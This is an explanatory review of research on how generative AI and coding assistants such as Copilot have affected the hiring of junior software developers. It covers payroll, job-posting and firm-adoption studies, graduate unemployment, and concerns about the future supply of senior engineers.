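Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran Lambert and Schindler's analysis on ADP records and got the opposite result. After accounting for remote work, they found that the young share of new hires fell by 1.52 percentage points more between 2019 and 2025 in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI. Remote work did not predict a fall. Starting in 2019 makes the fall linked to AI exposure look somewhat larger, since the same measure shows a rise of 0.59 points from 2018 to 2019, long before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler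 also define juniors by job level, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age.

This evidence does not rule out remote work as a partial explanation for the gap, but remote work cannot explain all of it, because the gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the later years, because controlling for them barely changes the estimate. However, the available measure mostly reflects how rates affect industries that produce goods.

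Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and say that the data cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed. Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg that the cause, whatever it is, is "not going away."

### Firms that adopt AI, in America and Denmark

Hosseini and Lichtinger provide stronger evidence about cause because they looked at what firms did instead of how exposed occupations are to AI. In the May 2026 version of their study, they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. They searched nearly 200 million postings for relevant terms and used a language model to discard those that only mentioned AI in passing. They identified 10,433 adopters among about 281,000 US firms. Like Raymond and Dillon, they used career histories from Revelio Labs and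 counted its bottom two job levels as junior. Revelio assigns these levels based on job titles, work histories and age.

Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% below the level implied by the other firms. Senior employment showed no break. Hosseini and Lichtinger again found a gap of about 9% when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and allowed for different trends in each industry. As in the payroll study, most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Separations of juniors also fell.

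The timing is a problem for this comparison. The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, but the method treats a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised such a job in 2025. Only about 30 firms a month advertised these jobs before 2023, so fewer than one in twenty of the eventual adopters had started. Most of the firms behind the early decline had not yet shown any sign of using AI by the study's definition. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior work and stopped recruiting in advance, but they cannot test this directly. Large technology and professional firms, which are more common among adopters, may also have been cutting junior jobs for other reasons.

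A second test, which measures time relative to each firm's own date of adoption, is more convincing. It shows no significant difference between adopters and other firms in the eight quarters before adoption, and an 8% fall in junior employment eight quarters after. But firms choose when to adopt, so a new strategy that favours senior staff could cause both the AI vacancy and the reduced hiring.

The tasks in junior jobs may also have changed. After ChatGPT's release, AI-exposed tasks became less common in adopters' postings for juniors relative to other firms' postings, though the estimate is only marginally significant. Postings for seniors showed no such change. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors were taking over work that seniors used to do, which is how a tool that helps novices most might have protected their jobs.

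In Denmark, by contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, including software development. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official employment records. Workers reported average time savings of about 3%. The study compared workers who used chatbots with those who did not, and employers who encouraged their use with those who did not. Its confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

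These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different outcomes. Earnings and hours describe people who have jobs, so they can remain steady while employers stop hiring beginners. The American payroll study also found little change in base pay. Timing may matter too, because the Danish surveys ended in 2024, when the payroll declines were only starting to become statistically significant with full controls. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a smaller commitment than hiring someone to redesign work around AI.

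The American result could also hold for adopters but not for the whole country. If the juniors whom adopters did not hire found work at other firms, junior employment would fall at adopters relative to those firms even though the total number of junior jobs stayed the same. The measured gap would also be larger than the adopters' own cuts, because the other firms would have gained juniors.

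## Firms that adopted a coding assistant, and the recovery in senior job postings, 2025 to 2026

Manning and colleagues proposed giving a coding assistant to randomly chosen firms, which would show its effect on hiring more clearly than comparing firms that chose for themselves whether to adopt one. Few companies would let researchers decide what software they buy, so Raymond and Dillon used the dates of old software contracts as a substitute for random assignment.

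A study released in November 2026 follows 5,414 firms every month from January 2021 to June 2025. All already used GitHub's business platform for storing and reviewing code, and together they employ about 38% of American programmers. GitHub began selling Copilot to them in January 2023. By mid-2025, 62% had bought at least one licence.

### Why comparing adopters with other firms misleads

Raymond and Dillon first compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that did not. After November 2022, technical hiring at the adopters fell 10.1% relative to the others, but their technical headcount rose 6.7%. Whether Copilot appears to destroy or create jobs therefore depends on which measure is used.

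The adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed down during 2022, before they could buy Copilot, so neither conclusion follows. Suppose a firm with 100 developers hires 30 people in 2021 and 10 a year after that, while 10 leave every year. Because of the 2021 boom, its hiring has fallen by two thirds, but it now has 120 developers instead of 100.

### Contract reviews scheduled before Copilot existed

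At a large company, legal, security and purchasing staff usually have to approve a new tool before developers can install it, and getting them together takes effort. These staff already met about once a year to review the number of licences in the company's GitHub contract. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy opportunity to consider Copilot nine months before a firm with a review in November.

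Raymond and Dillon identified each firm's first review after Copilot's launch, using the schedule as of December 2022. In each month, they compared firms that had reached that review with firms still waiting for it. Interest rates and the technology slump affected both groups, so neither should create a difference between the groups.

This comparison is valid only if early and late firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. The two groups had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of software engineers before the launch. Early firms were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had originally signed the biggest customers early in the year, but allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changes the results. An approaching review also doesn't seem to have led firms to buy Copilot early. About 4% of firms that hadn't yet adopted it did so each month before their review,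 and the rate jumped in the month of the review.

A year after their review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The fall in hiring began about five months after the review and is only just statistically significant. Technical job postings also fell, by about 14%, although that estimate is less certain. Vacancies did not stay open noticeably longer, which suggests that firms wanted fewer workers rather than that they struggled to find them.

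For the average firm in the sample, with 823 technical workers, a 7.6% cut in hiring means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or about 16 a year, which is 2% of technical headcount. The measured fall in headcount was 1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. Separations did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%.

### From 7.6% to 29%

The 7.6% is an average over all reviewed firms, including many that would have bought Copilot anyway and many that still did not buy it. To estimate the effect of Copilot itself, Raymond and Dillon assumed that a review affects hiring only by leading some firms to buy Copilot. Under that assumption, the whole fall in hiring happened at those firms.

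They did this calculation with quarterly data. Four quarters after the review, hiring was 0.073 log points lower and adoption was 21.5 percentage points higher:

*effect of adopting = −0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340 log points, or a fall of about 29%*

The same method gives 34% for the monthly figures. Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval for the quarterly estimate runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The study is therefore better evidence that Copilot reduced hiring than of the size of the reduction.

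Under most plausible assumptions, Copilot also explains no more than half of the hiring slump. Average technical hiring in the sample fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. If Copilot affected only firms that adopted because of a review, it explains 19% of that fall. If it affected every adopter equally, it explains 51%. Raymond and Dillon offer these figures as illustrations, since firms that rushed to buy Copilot may have responded differently from firms that waited for a review.

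### Fewer junior coders, more experienced seniors

The effect on hiring varied a great deal between groups. These are the estimates for firms that adopted because of their review, four quarters afterwards:

| Group | Change in quarterly hiring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
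| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The intervals are too wide to show that hiring of experienced engineers stayed the same. A comparison across eight technical roles gives stronger evidence of a difference between juniors and seniors. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to score how much of each role consisted of writing, testing, explaining or debugging code, based on job descriptions from LinkedIn profiles. Software engineers scored 47% and design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products, scored 5%.

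Hiring fell for juniors in roles with a lot of coding. The estimates for juniors are negative in all four of the most code-heavy roles and positive in the other four. With Copilot, the share of junior technical hires going into code-heavy roles falls from 72% to 52%. Overall, hiring did not fall clearly more in roles with more coding. Exposure scores for whole occupations would not show the junior decline, because they give junior and senior engineers the same score.

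Growth in a firm's total software work can't explain why its junior and senior hiring diverged. Hiring may have diverged because juniors often get small, well-defined coding tasks, while seniors combine coding with design decisions and responsibility for other teams' work. Seniors may also have taken over some of the juniors' tasks. The larger productivity gains that novices showed in earlier trials did not lead these firms to hire more of them.

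Firms also changed which experienced engineers they hired. Three to four quarters after the review, new hires had on average 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's or doctorate. The experience figure is less reliable because about half of the profiles lack a graduation date. Outside hires of experienced engineers fell by about 13%, while internal appointments did not clearly change. Experienced developers looking for a new employer may therefore also have had fewer openings.

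### Placebo tests and limits

Contract reviews might coincide with annual budgets, in which case hiring could fall after them even without Copilot. To test this, Raymond and Dillon moved every review back a year, to a time when companies could not buy Copilot, and found no significant effect. The test is limited because it covers only two quarters after each review, while most of the real effect appeared later. Technical hiring was about 3% lower two quarters after the placebo dates and about 5% lower two quarters after the real reviews, and neither figure is statistically significant. The test is more reassuring about junior software engineers, whose hiring barely changed after the placebo dates.

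A second test covered the hiring of accountants, whom nearly all the firms employ. Accountant hiring did not fall after the review, so a general freeze on office jobs is an unlikely explanation. A freeze across the whole technical department is also unlikely, because hiring fell mainly among junior coders.

The firms in the study are large and old, with an average of 8,284 employees and an average age of 47 years. A start-up might respond to cheaper software by building and hiring more. The data also end in June 2025, before most of these firms could have used coding agents widely. Like Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, this one cannot show what happened to developers as a whole. Other firms may have hired the people adopters turned away, and adopters may have taken business from competitors, who then hired less.

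Eleanor Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Lindsey Raymond, who is at MIT, acknowledges support from a Microsoft Research fellowship. These ties could bias the result in either direction. Microsoft might not want people to think Copilot takes jobs from young developers, but customers might welcome a tool that saves on staff.

### The recovery in software postings

Job postings for developers began to recover as the study's data ended. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, US software development postings on Indeed rose almost 15% between 24 February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level and roughly two thirds below their 2022 peak.

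Indeed Hiring Lab finds the timing of Claude Code's launch hard to ignore but does not conclude that it caused the recovery. Anthropic did not offer Claude Code to companies through its business plans until August 2025, so agents probably explain little of the early rise. Over the year to May 2026, postings generally recovered most in the occupations most exposed to AI. This could be because AI now complements these workers, or it could be an ordinary rebound, because postings in these occupations had fallen furthest since 2022.

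Senior jobs account for 71% of the rise in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and they made up 69.3% of all software postings in the first quarter of 2026. If Indeed Hiring Lab classified jobs in the same way for both figures, the new postings had almost the same share of senior jobs as the existing ones, and the 71% does not show a sharp turn towards senior staff. Jobs with AI in the title account for 37% of the rise, and some of these are also senior jobs.

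Most of the shift towards senior staff came before this recovery. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology postings grew by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over 1. Since the entry-level share was small to begin with, both groups may have lost a similar proportion of their share, perhaps about a fifth. This doesn't fit well with the idea that employers lost interest only in beginners.

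Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, says that demand is growing in the sectors most exposed to AI and describes a wage premium for developers with AI skills (Burleigh, 2026). More than 47% of software postings mentioned AI in April 2026. Employers may be asking for experience with coding tools in jobs they would have advertised anyway, so this figure does not show that AI created those jobs.

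### How postings can rise while young developers lose ground

The payroll records still showed large declines for developers aged 22 to 25 in July 2026. Total software postings can rise despite these declines because only 4.5% of them are entry-level. If every entry-level posting disappeared while the total rose from 100 to 115, Indeed would still report a 15% increase.

Hiring of young developers can also recover from a very low level and still be lower than the number who turn 26 and leave the group. The two sources also cover different employers, because new start-ups can advertise on Indeed but are missing from the main payroll sample.

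Job postings can rise while employment falls. For example, a firm might dismiss ten developers and advertise for eight with different skills. Burleigh reports that the layoff rate in the information sector, which includes media and telecommunications as well as software, doubled in a year to 2.4%, and that Indeed attributes the increase partly to AI. The Copilot study found no clear rise in separations up to mid-2025, but that may not hold for 2026.

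### Computing graduates and the employers who might hire them

About 7.1% of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates are unemployed, according to the Associated Press article *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Graduates in philosophy and art history have higher employment rates. This is partly because so many students chose computing during the boom. The number of recent computing graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. Even with 7.1% unemployment, many more of them probably have jobs than a decade ago, though not always in computing.

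A larger supply of graduates can raise unemployment even if demand does not fall. It does not explain why fewer young developers have jobs, because extra applicants do not by themselves reduce the number of jobs. Competition may ease in a few years, since enrolment in computer and information science at four-year institutions had fallen 8.4% by spring 2026.

Anthropic says AI has reduced its own junior hiring. In an October 2026 report, it said entry-level workers had fallen since March 2025 from nearly 30% of technical hires to 9%, and from about 21% of technical headcount to 14%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, says outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing. Anthropic sells coding agents and was preparing to list its shares, so it benefits if people believe its products can do this work. A falling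 share also need not mean fewer juniors. If a company goes from 100 technical hires to 333 while the junior share drops from 30% to 9%, it still hires about 30 juniors.

Some smaller employers are looking for graduates while large firms hire fewer of them. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a civil engineering firm that hired a new graduate to promote AI among its staff, and a forestry company that contacted Georgia Tech for help with AI. Universities say most of their graduates eventually find work, increasingly at businesses like these. It is unclear whether such businesses hire enough graduates to make up for the decline at large firms.

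### Where future senior developers would come from

Senior developers usually start as juniors, so a long fall in junior hiring could leave employers short of experienced staff later. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, warned in Hollingsworth and Forster's report that firms would lack mid-career workers within a few years. Each firm has a reason to ignore the problem, because training a junior costs money now and the junior may later take those skills to a competitor.

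Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six senior engineers and eight computing students or recent graduates in South Korea. Several seniors said they now used AI to do work they would once have given to juniors. One start-up founder had let many juniors go and saw no effect on productivity. He had learned by debugging and writing simple code as a part-time developer, and he said nobody had a solution to the question of who would become the next senior.

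The students worried that they were learning less even before they started work. One had tried to do his assignments without AI, but gave up when classmates who used it got nearly perfect scores. He got the same grade in two similar courses, but felt he had learned much more in the one where he did the work himself. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, heard related concerns from 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. The participants mainly used AI for work they could check, but checking requires knowledge that people don't gain from shallow learning.

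These interviews help explain how the supply of senior developers could shrink, but not how likely that is. Yu and Moon recruited people they knew or had professional links to, spoke to them once, and did not test their skills. None of the eight younger participants had started a career. AI use at work is also unusually high in South Korea, where large technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting juniors in annual groups. One senior at a large company disagreed with the others, saying juniors there did much the same work as before, but with AI.

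Employers could also start training more juniors if experienced developers became scarce, because higher salaries for seniors would make training more worthwhile. One of the Korean seniors described a team that already teaches newcomers deliberately. A newcomer's first task can be as small as adding a missing full stop, but they take the change through review and release themselves before moving on to harder problems. The warning would matter less if coding agents took over senior work too, since employers would then need fewer people to replace today's seniors.
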